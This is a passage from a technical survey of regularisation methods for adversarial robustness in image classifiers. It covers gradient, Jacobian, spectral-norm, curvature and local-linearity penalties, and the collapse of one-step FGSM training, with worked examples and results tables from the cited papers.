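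Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that the pattern itself causes robustness. It is at least evidence that a network can become robust without an explicit limit on the gradient's size. But training toward smooth, edge-like gradients could still shrink them as a side effect, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its size. The results also depended strongly on the exact form of the term. When the researchers aligned the loss-input gradient with the edges, training did not converge. When they aligned the absolute values of the class gradient, training converged on a shortcut in which the gradient was concentrated on edges but flipped its sign from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust.

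### A penalty without input gradients

A gradient penalty needs less computation than multi-step adversarial training, but double backpropagation still takes two and a half times as much as ordinary training. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, group the less computationally demanding alternatives to multi-step adversarial training into methods that reuse computation between updates, methods that take fewer attack steps, and methods that penalise the local shape of the loss, which include gradient penalties. They point out that all of these still differentiate with respect to the input, and propose a regulariser that does not.

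Johnson and Rim's method starts by rewriting ReLU. For any vector z, ReLU(z) is half the sum of z and its absolute value |z|, and a single reflection takes z to |z|. A ReLU layer therefore acts on z as the identity matrix minus vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector available from the forward pass. Substituting this into every layer and multiplying out gives a fixed linear map plus a correction that depends on the input. With K weight matrices, the correction has rank at most K − 1, so it responds to only a few input directions. The method penalises the network's response along those directions.

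Johnson and Rim first checked that the directions matter to attackers. On MNIST, removing them from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Training with the regulariser took about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, slightly less than three-step adversarial training. The regulariser matched three-step training for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 2% of the image's length, and 40-step training up to 1.2%. Adversarial training was better beyond those sizes, because a larger perturbation switches more units on or off and the expansion no longer describes the network. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST and do not claim that the result carries over to larger images. For those, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues have stronger evidence for gradient penalties.

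## Penalising the Jacobian of the output

A gradient penalty acts on J(x)ᵀ(p − e_y), which can be tiny where J(x) is large, as it was in the two-layer example with the second weight matrix multiplied by 10. A Jacobian penalty acts on the scores themselves, usually by adding the squared Frobenius norm to the loss:

loss(x, y) + (λ/2) ‖J(x)‖_F².

The same multiplication raises this penalty a hundredfold, since ‖J(x)‖_F² goes from 13 to 1,300. The penalty doesn't depend on the label, so it can be used on unlabelled inputs during training.

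A small Jacobian isn't enough for robustness, though. Dividing every score by 10 would lower the penalty without moving any decision boundary. What matters is the size of the margin relative to the Jacobian, and Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, work out the relation to first order. The distance from x to the boundary between two classes is roughly the difference between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their rows of J(x). That length is at most √2 ‖J(x)‖_F, so

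distance to the nearest boundary ≥ margin / (√2 ‖J(x)‖_F), approximately.

At x = (1, 1) in the example, the margin is 1 and the Frobenius norm is 3.61, so the bound is 0.20. The true distance is 0.28. Cross-entropy training raises the margin and the penalty lowers the norm, and both changes raise the bound. Rescaling the scores leaves the bound unchanged.

### From autoencoders to classifiers

Jacobian penalties predate their use as a defence against adversarial examples. In 2011 Rifai and colleagues introduced contractive autoencoders, which penalise the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into an internal code. In 2014 Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the Jacobian of a whole classifier to defend it against adversarial examples. According to Hoffman and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio did not implement this penalty because of the computation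 it would need, and instead penalised the Jacobian of each layer separately.

The layer-wise penalty is a stronger constraint than necessary because it counts stretching that later layers undo. In the two-layer example, the layers' Frobenius norms are √5 and √10, whose product is 7.07, while the norm of the whole Jacobian is 3.61. Hoffman and colleagues cite several later papers in which the layer-wise penalty lowered clean accuracy and improved robustness only marginally.

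Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, implemented the penalty on the whole network. They wanted better accuracy on new data, and a bound on the generalisation error suggested penalising the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the training points. Differentiating a spectral norm requires a singular value decomposition, so they used the Frobenius norm instead. The squared spectral norm is at most the squared Frobenius norm and at least the squared Frobenius norm divided by the rank of the matrix, so reducing the Frobenius norm also limits the spectral norm.

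Their exact method computes the Jacobian one row at a time, with one backward pass per class. On MNIST, which has ten classes, a training step took ten times as long as usual. For larger problems they used a per-layer approximation. For each training image, it picks one class at random, differentiates that class's output with respect to the layer's input, and penalises the squared length of this gradient. It treats the layer's input as fixed. On ImageNet this added 58% to the training time.

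The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The MNIST baseline used weight decay, and the rows for residual networks used the per-layer approximation.

| Data and network | Training images | Baseline | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1,000 | 94.00 | 96.03 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50,000 | 99.10 | 99.35 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2,500 | 60.86 | 66.15 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 50,000 | 87.44 | 88.95 |
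| CIFAR-10, residual | 2,500 | 55.69 | 62.79 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 50,000, augmented | 93.34 | 94.32 |
| ImageNet, residual | All | 28.29 | 35.69 |
| ImageNet, residual | All, augmented | 46.75 | 47.51 |

The penalty helped most when data were scarce. On ImageNet without augmentation, it lowered training accuracy from 89.8% to 59.5% and raised test accuracy by more than 7 points, so it clearly reduced overfitting. Augmentation with random crops and colour changes gave most of the same benefit, and adding the penalty then gained less than a point. Sokolić and colleagues also tested hand-gesture classifiers on people who were not in the training set. The penalty raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points, but accuracy stayed below 47%. They did not test the networks against adversarial attacks.

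They took the Jacobian after softmax, which brings back part of the problem with the loss-input gradient because softmax is nearly flat when one probability is close to 1. In the two-layer example, multiplying the second weight matrix by 10 reduces the Frobenius norm of this Jacobian from about 1.0 to 0.002. Jakubovitz and Giryes report that Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori found in 2017 that penalising the Jacobian of the logits gave better generalisation than penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities. Later work has mostly used the logits.

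### A second phase of training

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained each network in the ordinary way and then continued training with the penalty, so the method can be applied to an existing network. On MNIST, adding the penalty after ordinary training gave slightly better clean accuracy (98.44% against 98.35%) and robustness than using it from the start.

They measured robustness mainly with DeepFool, an attack that treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the prediction changes. The score is the average length of the perturbation it needs, as a percentage of the length of the image, so higher is better. They compared the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training, the loss-gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, and a "cross-Lipschitz" penalty on the differences between every pair of rows of the Jacobian.

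| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST DeepFool | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08 | 20.67 | 88.79 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03 | 22.38 | 88.88 | 1.23 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25 | 23.43 | 88.56 | 1.43 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64 | 29.03 | 88.91 | 2.08 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44 | 34.24 | 89.16 | 3.42 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00 | 36.29 | 88.49 | 6.03 |

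The Jacobian penalty almost tripled the distance on CIFAR-10 without any loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it raised the distance from 0.61% to 1.55%. The loss-gradient penalty raised it to only 0.76% but had better clean accuracy (62.6% against 59.2%). The cross-Lipschitz penalty took too long to run with 100 classes.

A stronger penalty did not always increase the distance. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the distance to 4.83% and lowered clean accuracy to 86.3%. At λ = 5, the distance fell to 4.60% and clean accuracy fell further, to 81.5%.

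Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried applying the Jacobian penalty to an earlier layer's output instead of the logits. On MNIST, the DeepFool distance was 34.2% with the penalty on the logits, 28.2% with it one layer earlier and 23.2% with it two layers earlier. They attribute this to the remaining layers, which the penalty does not reach and which can grow to compensate.

Under FGSM, the Jacobian penalty again did better than the alternatives. Under an attack that changes one pixel at a time by a large amount, it did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes expected some weakness against this attack, because the Frobenius norm controls the response to perturbations of small Euclidean length, which excludes large changes to a few pixels.

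The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing than the comparison among penalties. Their adversarial training, which mixed a limited share of altered images into each batch, barely moved the DeepFool distance on CIFAR-10, from 1.21% to 1.23%, whereas multi-step adversarial training in Finlay and Oberman's experiments raised robust accuracy by tens of points. On MNIST, a share of altered images above 10% made the network less robust. The evaluation also included no PGD attack with a fixed budget. The comparison among penalties is good evidence that penalising the logits' Jacobian moves boundaries further away than penalising the loss gradient does, at least at the strengths tested.

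### Noise on the inputs

A network can also acquire something close to a Jacobian penalty from random noise on its training inputs. Christopher Bishop showed this in 1995. Suppose that the loss is the squared error ‖f(x) − y‖², and that training adds noise δ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². Where the network is linear around x, the loss on the noisy input is

‖f(x) + J(x)δ − y‖² = ‖f(x) − y‖² + 2(f(x) − y)·J(x)δ + ‖J(x)δ‖².

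The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. In the last term, products of different entries of δ average to zero and each squared entry averages to σ², which leaves σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J(x). The average loss is therefore

‖f(x) − y‖² + σ² ‖J(x)‖_F².

If the network is curved, there is another term of the same order in σ, the error f(x) − y multiplied by second derivatives of f. Bishop argued that this term vanishes near the minimum of the loss, where the errors average to zero.

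With cross-entropy the equivalence is weaker. The same expansion gives an average rise in the loss of

(σ²/2) Σ_c p_c ‖J_c − J̄‖²,

where J_c is the row of the Jacobian for class c and J̄ is the average of the rows, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If one probability is close to 1, the average is almost equal to that row and the sum almost vanishes. In the two-layer example the sum is 2.56. Multiplying the second weight matrix by 10 reduces it to 0.06, although the squared Frobenius norm rises to 1,300. Noise combined with cross-entropy therefore penalises the Jacobian mainly where the network is unsure.

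The other drawback is that the penalty is estimated by sampling. With σ = 0.1 in the example, the noise raises the loss by 0.013 on average, but a single draw typically changes it by about 0.1, up or down. Training has to average over many draws before the penalty is distinguishable from these fluctuations.

### One random projection

Random vectors are more useful on the output side. Hoffman and colleagues estimate the squared Frobenius norm without computing the Jacobian, using the identity

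‖J(x)‖_F² = C · E‖vᵀJ(x)‖²,

where C is the number of classes, v is a random vector of length 1 with one entry per class, and E denotes the average over v. The factor C arises because the C squared entries of v add up to 1, so each averages 1/C. Products of different entries average to zero. The average of ‖vᵀJ(x)‖² is then the sum of the squared row lengths divided by C.

A training step goes as follows.

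1. Run the network forwards and keep the logits.
2. For each image, draw C numbers from a normal distribution and divide them by the length of the resulting vector to get v.
3. Multiply the logits by v and add up the products, which gives a single number. One backward pass from that number to the pixels gives vᵀJ(x).
4. Square the entries of vᵀJ(x), add them up, multiply by C and average over the batch.
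5. Add λ/2 times the result to the loss and differentiate the sum with respect to the weights.

Step 3 takes one backward pass whether there are ten classes or a thousand. The exact method needs C of them.

Hoffman and colleagues include the factor C in the identity and in their pseudocode but omit it from their written formula for the sampled estimate. Implementing that formula literally gives a penalty that is 10 times too weak on MNIST and 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet for the same λ.

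In the two-layer example, J(x) = diag(2, 3), and the estimate from one projection is 2(4v₁² + 9v₂²). This ranges from 8 to 18 depending on the direction of v, and its average is 13, the correct value. Hoffman and colleagues derive the variance in general. Relative to the square of the true value, it is at most

2(C − 1)/(C + 2),

which is below 2 for any network and any number of classes. The worst case is a Jacobian of rank one. With ten classes, a single estimate can have a standard deviation of up to 122% of the true value, but errors for different images in a batch are independent and partly cancel. For a batch of 100 images with Jacobians of similar size, the figure falls to about 12%.

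Varga and colleagues had already used the same estimator, but did not analyse its error and looked only at generalisation. Hoffman and colleagues trained MNIST networks with the exact norm, one projection and three projections, and found almost no difference in accuracy or in the final size of the Jacobian. With one projection, training on MNIST took about 1.3 times as long as usual. The largest slowdown they measured was about 2 times, for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

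### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hoffman and colleagues compared the Jacobian penalty with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The penalty made the Jacobian much smaller, as measured by its Frobenius norm on the test set. The MNIST network used the smooth tanh activation and the CIFAR-10 network used ReLU.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
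|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 98.9 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2 | 4.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6 | 21.5 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 | 1.1 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

On MNIST the Jacobian norm fell by a factor of 30 with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it fell by a factor of almost 29 and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Dropout had the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the largest Jacobian norm, so high clean accuracy does not require a small Jacobian at the test points.

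With little data, Hoffman and colleagues also saw smaller gains than Sokolić and colleagues. With 30 MNIST images per class, the penalty raised accuracy from 90.4% to 91.3%, about as much as weight decay did. This may be because Hoffman and colleagues kept λ = 0.01 throughout, which they had chosen on MNIST for clean accuracy and resistance to noise, while Sokolić and colleagues chose λ on a separate validation set. When Hoffman and colleagues tested MNIST networks on digits from the US postal service, the penalty raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%. Weight decay reached 83.3%, and all three regularisers together reached 85.7%.

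The penalised MNIST network was the most resistant of the group to random noise. It also beat adversarial training under PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the adversarial training was mild. It used single FGSM steps with ε between 0 and 0.01, while the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. On CIFAR-10 the penalty helped against noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the PGD results were mixed when Hoffman and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. They found that adjusting λ could typically double the distance to the nearest adversarial example with little loss of clean accuracy.

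Hoffman and colleagues' ImageNet results are preliminary, with one run of an 18-layer residual network for each of four values of λ. The penalty improved resistance to the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks but not visibly to white noise. This is surprising because the Frobenius norm governs the average response to such noise. They suggest that the network trained without the penalty already handled noise well.

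The choice of activation may matter here, as it did for the loss-gradient penalty. Hoffman and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the derivative of the Jacobian penalty with respect to each weight and bias. Under this formula, the penalty can change the biases of the tanh network but not those of a ReLU network. The penalty on a single score's gradient can't change a ReLU network's biases either.

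### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

Neither Sokolić and colleagues nor Hoffman and colleagues chose the Frobenius norm because an attacker cares about it. They chose it because it is easy to compute. To find the norm that an attack does exploit, suppose that the attacker wants to change the scores as much as possible, regardless of the label, and that the network is linear within the budget. The largest possible change is

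max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q = ε ‖J(x)‖_{p→q}.

The quantity on the right is an operator norm, the largest factor by which J(x) can stretch a vector when its length is measured in the ℓp norm before multiplication and the ℓq norm after. With p = q = 2 it is the spectral norm. Adding the change in the scores under attack to the training loss is therefore the same as penalising an operator norm. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proved a formal version of this connection in *Adversarial training is a form of data-dependent operator norm regularization* (2020).

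The attack follows the usual algorithm for computing the norm. For p = q = 2, the gradient of ‖J(x)δ‖ with respect to δ points along J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ. If the attacker repeatedly sets δ to the largest perturbation the budget allows in that direction, each step multiplies δ by J(x)ᵀJ(x) and rescales it. This is power iteration, which converges to the direction that J(x) stretches most.

The result depends on the choice of loss and on the network being linear within the perturbation budget. If the attacker raises the cross-entropy instead, the first-order effect is the loss-gradient penalty that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived, and a confident network can again have a small penalty despite a large Jacobian. Jakubovitz and Giryes give a small illustration of what happens further from the clean input. Their adversarial training left the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian almost unchanged on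 clean MNIST images, at 0.141 against 0.140 for ordinary training, but reduced it from 0.188 to 0.143 on images altered by DeepFool. The Jacobian penalty reduced the norm to 0.032 on clean images and 0.055 on altered ones.

### Frobenius, spectral or two-to-infinity

The spectral norm is the relevant quantity when an attacker has an ℓ2 budget, and the Frobenius norm can exceed it by a factor of up to the square root of the number of classes. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, found that the squared Frobenius norm was 32 times the squared spectral norm for an ordinary residual network on CIFAR-100. The Frobenius norm was therefore about 5.7 times the spectral norm, and a Frobenius penalty on that network acts mostly on directions other than the worst one.

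Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, penalise the spectral norm of the Jacobian directly, estimating it by power iteration. For each image, they record which ReLU units are on. They then pass a random input-sized vector forwards through the network with that on-off pattern fixed and all biases set to zero, which multiplies the vector by J(x). Passing the result backwards multiplies it by J(x)ᵀ. The estimate of the norm is the length of the vector after the backward pass divided by its length before. In the two-layer example, starting from a vector with equal entries, the estimate is 2.73 after one round and 2.93 after two, and the true value is 3. Johansson and colleagues found one round accurate enough for training. Their method took slightly longer than penalising the spectral norms of the weight matrices, and about a hundredth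 of the time of an exact calculation.

They compared it with other penalties on CIFAR-10, on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). These are clean accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.59 | 94.36 | 90.35 |
| Weight decay | 89.94 | 95.58 | 90.64 |
| Spectral norms of the weights | 89.37 | 95.72 | 90.66 |
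| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 90.21 | 96.39 | 91.00 |
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | 90.20 | 96.61 | 91.10 |

Both Jacobian penalties did better than the penalty on the weights, which fits the idea that a loose upper bound restricts the network more than necessary. The two Jacobian penalties performed almost equally well, and on CIFAR-10 every difference among the penalties was about one standard deviation or less.

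No method was the most robust across both data sets and all attacks, although the exact spectral penalty resisted PGD best on KMNIST. The methods differed little against white noise. Johansson and colleagues also tested Hoffman and colleagues' explanation that the penalty works by pushing decision boundaries away from the data. On KMNIST all the penalties gave decision regions of similar size, yet weight decay protected poorly against attacks. However, they measured these regions along random directions from each image, whereas an attacker picks the worst direction, so a region can look large in this test and still have a boundary close by.

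Tsyganov and colleagues propose a third choice, which they call the two-to-infinity norm. Each pixel has a list of derivatives, one for each score, and the norm is the largest Euclidean length among these lists, so it depends on the most influential pixel. To estimate it, they multiply a vector of random signs by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, and multiply the result entry by entry by the same signs. This gives a noisy estimate of the squared length of every pixel's list. They average four such estimates, pick the pixel with the largest value, and compute the length of its list exactly.

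The earlier power method for the two-to-infinity norm can converge to the wrong row, which the exact final step avoids. For the matrix diag(2, 1), whose norm is 2, the power method converges to the smaller row and returns 1 in about 30% of random starts.

They trained a residual network on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images, and attacked it with two PGD steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. On TinyImageNet, robust accuracy was 20.2% without a Jacobian penalty, 20.7% with the Frobenius norm, 20.0% with the spectral norm, 19.7% with the ℓ∞ operator norm and 23.4% with the two-to-infinity norm. On CIFAR-100, it was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius norm and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity norm. Applying the new penalty once every 50 training steps still improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to one percentage point and added almost no training time.

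The theory does not easily explain the ranking. By the argument of Roth and colleagues, the length of a single pixel's derivatives governs attacks with an ℓ1 budget, but the tests used an ℓ∞ budget. More importantly, the gains are small and the attack is weak. Finlay and Oberman's loss-gradient penalty gave much larger gains on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, against stronger attacks. Tsyganov and colleagues compared the norms at penalty strengths that hardly changed the network's robustness, and the order could differ at strengths that change it more.

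### Back to one layer at a time

The layer-wise penalty that Gu and Rigazio fell back on has returned in a simpler form. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, adds the following term to the loss, where L is the number of layers, φ′(z_i) is the slope of the activation function at unit i, and W_i is the row of weights feeding that unit:

(λ/L) Σ over layers Σ over units φ′(z_i)² ‖W_i‖².

The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of one layer's Jacobian. For ReLU it is the sum of the squared weights into the active units, so it amounts to weight decay that skips inactive units. Computing it takes only a few lines of code and no derivative with respect to the input.

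Martnishn trained 960 small fully connected networks, covering four activation functions, six regularisers, eight data sets and five random seeds, with the same λ for DREG throughout. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.55% with dropout, 76.43% with spectral normalisation, 76.36% with a loss-gradient penalty and 76.27% with no regulariser. DREG's lead was statistically significant over no regulariser, weight decay and the loss-gradient penalty, but not over dropout or spectral normalisation. The largest gain, 1.29 points over the average of the other methods, came on a small MNIST training set in which 40% of the labels were wrong.

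Martnishn also reports that spectral normalisation and DREG lost the least accuracy between clean and noisy data. However, the clean and noisy groups contain partly different data sets, so the drop reflects both the noise and differences in task difficulty. The study included no adversarial attacks and does not resolve the old objection that a layer-wise penalty gives little robustness.

Martnishn suggests that DREG could help large language models because it did well with GELU, an activation function common in them. The text experiments give little support for this. DREG scored 0.15 points above the average of the other methods on sentences from film reviews and 0.02 below it on Yelp reviews, and the networks were small classifiers without attention layers.

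Text is discrete, so a penalty on a language model's input-output Jacobian would have to use derivatives with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. Replacing one word with another is a jump between embeddings, and the derivative at the first embedding may describe the effect of that jump poorly. The number of outputs is less of an obstacle, even though a language model has one score for each entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Hoffman and colleagues' estimator would still need only one extra backward pass per projection, and its relative variance would stay below 2.

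## Why a small gradient at the data points is not enough

As with jumps between words, an attacker moves an image a finite distance, while a gradient or Jacobian penalty measures a derivative at a single point. The case for either penalty therefore rests on several steps, each of which can fail. Training must make the derivative small at the training images. The derivative must then stay small throughout a ball around each image, so that the scores cannot change enough inside the ball to alter the prediction. Finally, the same must hold around test images.

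### Rescaling the scores

Even a derivative that is small throughout the ball does not protect the prediction if the margin is small as well. The two-layer example shows this most simply. At x = (1, 1), with class 2 as the label, multiplying or dividing the second weight matrix by 10 has these effects:

| Second weight matrix | Margin | Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | Length of the loss-input gradient | Margin divided by the length of its gradient |
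|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Original | 1 | 3.61 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 10 | 36.1 | 0.0016 | 0.28 |

The decision boundary is 0.28 away in every row, but only the last column reflects that. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shrinks whether the scores are divided or multiplied, because dividing them shrinks the Jacobian and multiplying them pushes the probability of the network's answer close to 1.

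The division raises the cross-entropy loss at this point from 0.31 to 0.64, so cross-entropy discourages it. The multiplication lowers both the cross-entropy and the penalty on the loss-input gradient. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can therefore reduce both terms by growing more confident. A Jacobian penalty discourages the multiplication, which is a good reason to prefer it to a penalty on the loss-input gradient.

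Defensive distillation rescales the scores by changing the temperature, the number that divides them before softmax. Finlay and Oberman explain that neither a very high temperature nor one near zero helps, because their lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example falls to zero in both cases. A very high temperature shrinks the Jacobian of the probabilities but also makes them nearly equal, so the gap between them vanishes. A temperature near zero keeps the gap wide but sends the Lipschitz constant to infinity.

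Rescaling the scores also reveals an error in a theoretical argument. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness as the gap between two scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient, then equates the average of this ratio with the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. That cannot be right, because multiplying the scores by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged but raises the squared norm a hundredfold.

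### Flat at the point, steep beside it

A derivative can also be small at an image and large a short distance away. Suppose that a network's margin depends on the change t in one pixel as

margin = 1 − ReLU(100(t − 0.01)).

At the clean image t is 0, the ReLU is off, and the slope is zero, so every penalty on the first derivative is also zero. Beyond t = 0.01 the margin falls at a rate of 100, and beyond t = 0.02 the prediction is wrong.

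With a budget of 0.03, FGSM computes a gradient of zero and leaves the image unchanged. PGD also fails if it starts from the clean image. If it starts from a random t between −0.03 and 0.03, it has a one-in-three chance of landing on the slope and succeeding. With ten random starts, the chance that all ten fail is about 2%.

### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, asked whether adversarial training works by making the loss less curved. They measured curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, this matrix has 3,072 eigenvalues, each giving the curvature along one direction. On 100 test images, only a few eigenvalues were large for an ordinary network, and fine-tuning on adversarial examples made them much smaller.

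The flatter loss also made weak attacks almost as effective as strong ones. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the original network classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network classified 61.0% correctly under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

To connect curvature with robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation. Let g be the loss-input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and c the rise in loss that would change the prediction. The ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example is then at least

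(‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

More curvature lowers this bound even if the gradient stays the same. An upper bound has the same form, with ‖g‖ replaced by the component of g along the direction of greatest curvature, so the two bounds coincide when the gradient points in that direction. The average cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors.

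In the two-layer example, the gradient lies exactly along the direction of greatest curvature. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, c/‖g‖, is 0.39, the quadratic estimate is 0.285, and the true distance is 0.277. Multiplying the second weight matrix by 10 raises the linear estimate to 423 and the quadratic estimate to 4.8, but the true distance is still 0.277. Second derivatives at the data point help only if a quadratic describes the loss all the way to the boundary.

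Their penalty, CURE, avoids part of this problem by comparing gradients a finite step apart:

‖∇ₓ loss(x + hz) − ∇ₓ loss(x)‖₂².

Here z is a vector of length 1 along the signs of the gradient, and h is the step size. A finite step matters especially for ReLU networks, whose scores have no second derivative at all within a region. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned trained CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty for 20 epochs. These are their accuracies in per cent, under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

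| Network and measure | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| Wide ResNet, robust | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

CURE came within 4 to 7 points of adversarial training, and its penalty needed two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack. The result supports the paper's claim that low curvature is a cause of robustness and not just a by-product of adversarial training.

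Lowering curvature may not always require a penalty. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, prove under idealised assumptions that stochastic gradient descent with a larger learning rate ends at solutions with lower input curvature. They studied whether an attacker can change the heat maps that explain a prediction, so their result does not establish that the predictions themselves become more robust.

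### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the failure of the linear approximation over the whole budget. Their quantity γ is the largest gap, over all allowed perturbations, between the true loss and the first-order prediction:

γ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇ₓ loss(x)|.

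The change in the loss under any allowed perturbation is then at most |δ·∇ₓ loss(x)| + γ. In the two-layer example with ε = 0.25, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.336 and γ is 0.177, which add up to the true rise of 0.513. When the second weight matrix is multiplied by 10, the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.0006, but the true rise is 2.58, nearly all of it from γ. A penalty on γ is therefore large for this network, while a gradient penalty is small and makes the network look robust when it is not.

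Training adds both terms to the loss, at the perturbation where the linear approximation fails most. Finding this perturbation takes a few gradient steps, so the method still needs an inner search, as adversarial training does. Qin and colleagues show that, for cross-entropy, the gradient term is at most √(2γ/p) up to an approximation error, where p is the probability of the correct class. Penalising γ alone can therefore be enough, though keeping both terms worked better on ImageNet.

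They tested CIFAR-10 networks with an untargeted attack and a stronger multi-targeted attack, which tries each wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works. All the networks below are wide residual networks with a smooth activation, and the perturbation budget is 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions.

| Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
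|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| TRADES | 88.11 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| CURE | 84.45 | 47.69 | 45.51 |
| Local linearity | 86.28 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weaker, untargeted attack but third under the stronger one, so a ranking based only on the weaker attack would have been wrong.

On ImageNet at 4/255, local linearity regularisation with two inner steps reached 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. It trained in 7 hours, while adversarial training took 36 hours on the same 128 processor cores. This comparison is weaker than the one on CIFAR-10, because Qin and colleagues used only the first 1,000 test images and did not run the multi-targeted attack, which needed too much computation with 1,000 classes. At 16/255, the method had no advantage in robustness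 and lost almost 13 points of clean accuracy.

### The collapse of one-step adversarial training

One-step adversarial training relies on the same linear approximation as the gradient penalty, and it can fail suddenly. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with different numbers of steps. With one or two steps, γ rose to around 10 and robust accuracy was 0.0%. With four steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was 45.9%. Increasing to 16 steps added only 0.2 percentage points.

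Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, which they call gradient alignment, fell from 0.95 to 0.05. After the collapse, the gradient at the image was almost unrelated to the gradient nearby, so FGSM produced harmless training examples and the network learned to classify those.

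Wong and colleagues had proposed starting FGSM from a random point, and thought it helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it only postponed the collapse. The largest workable perturbation budget rose from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy at 10/255 was zero. They argue that the random start helps because it makes perturbations smaller on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate for smaller perturbations. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did almost as well, with 45.35% robust accuracy against 45.60% with the random start.

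The collapse can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, and traced it to one filter, which had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. On clean images the filter's output was mostly negative, so most of the ReLUs after it were off, but a little random noise switched on nearly half of them. This is the one-pixel example on a larger scale. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

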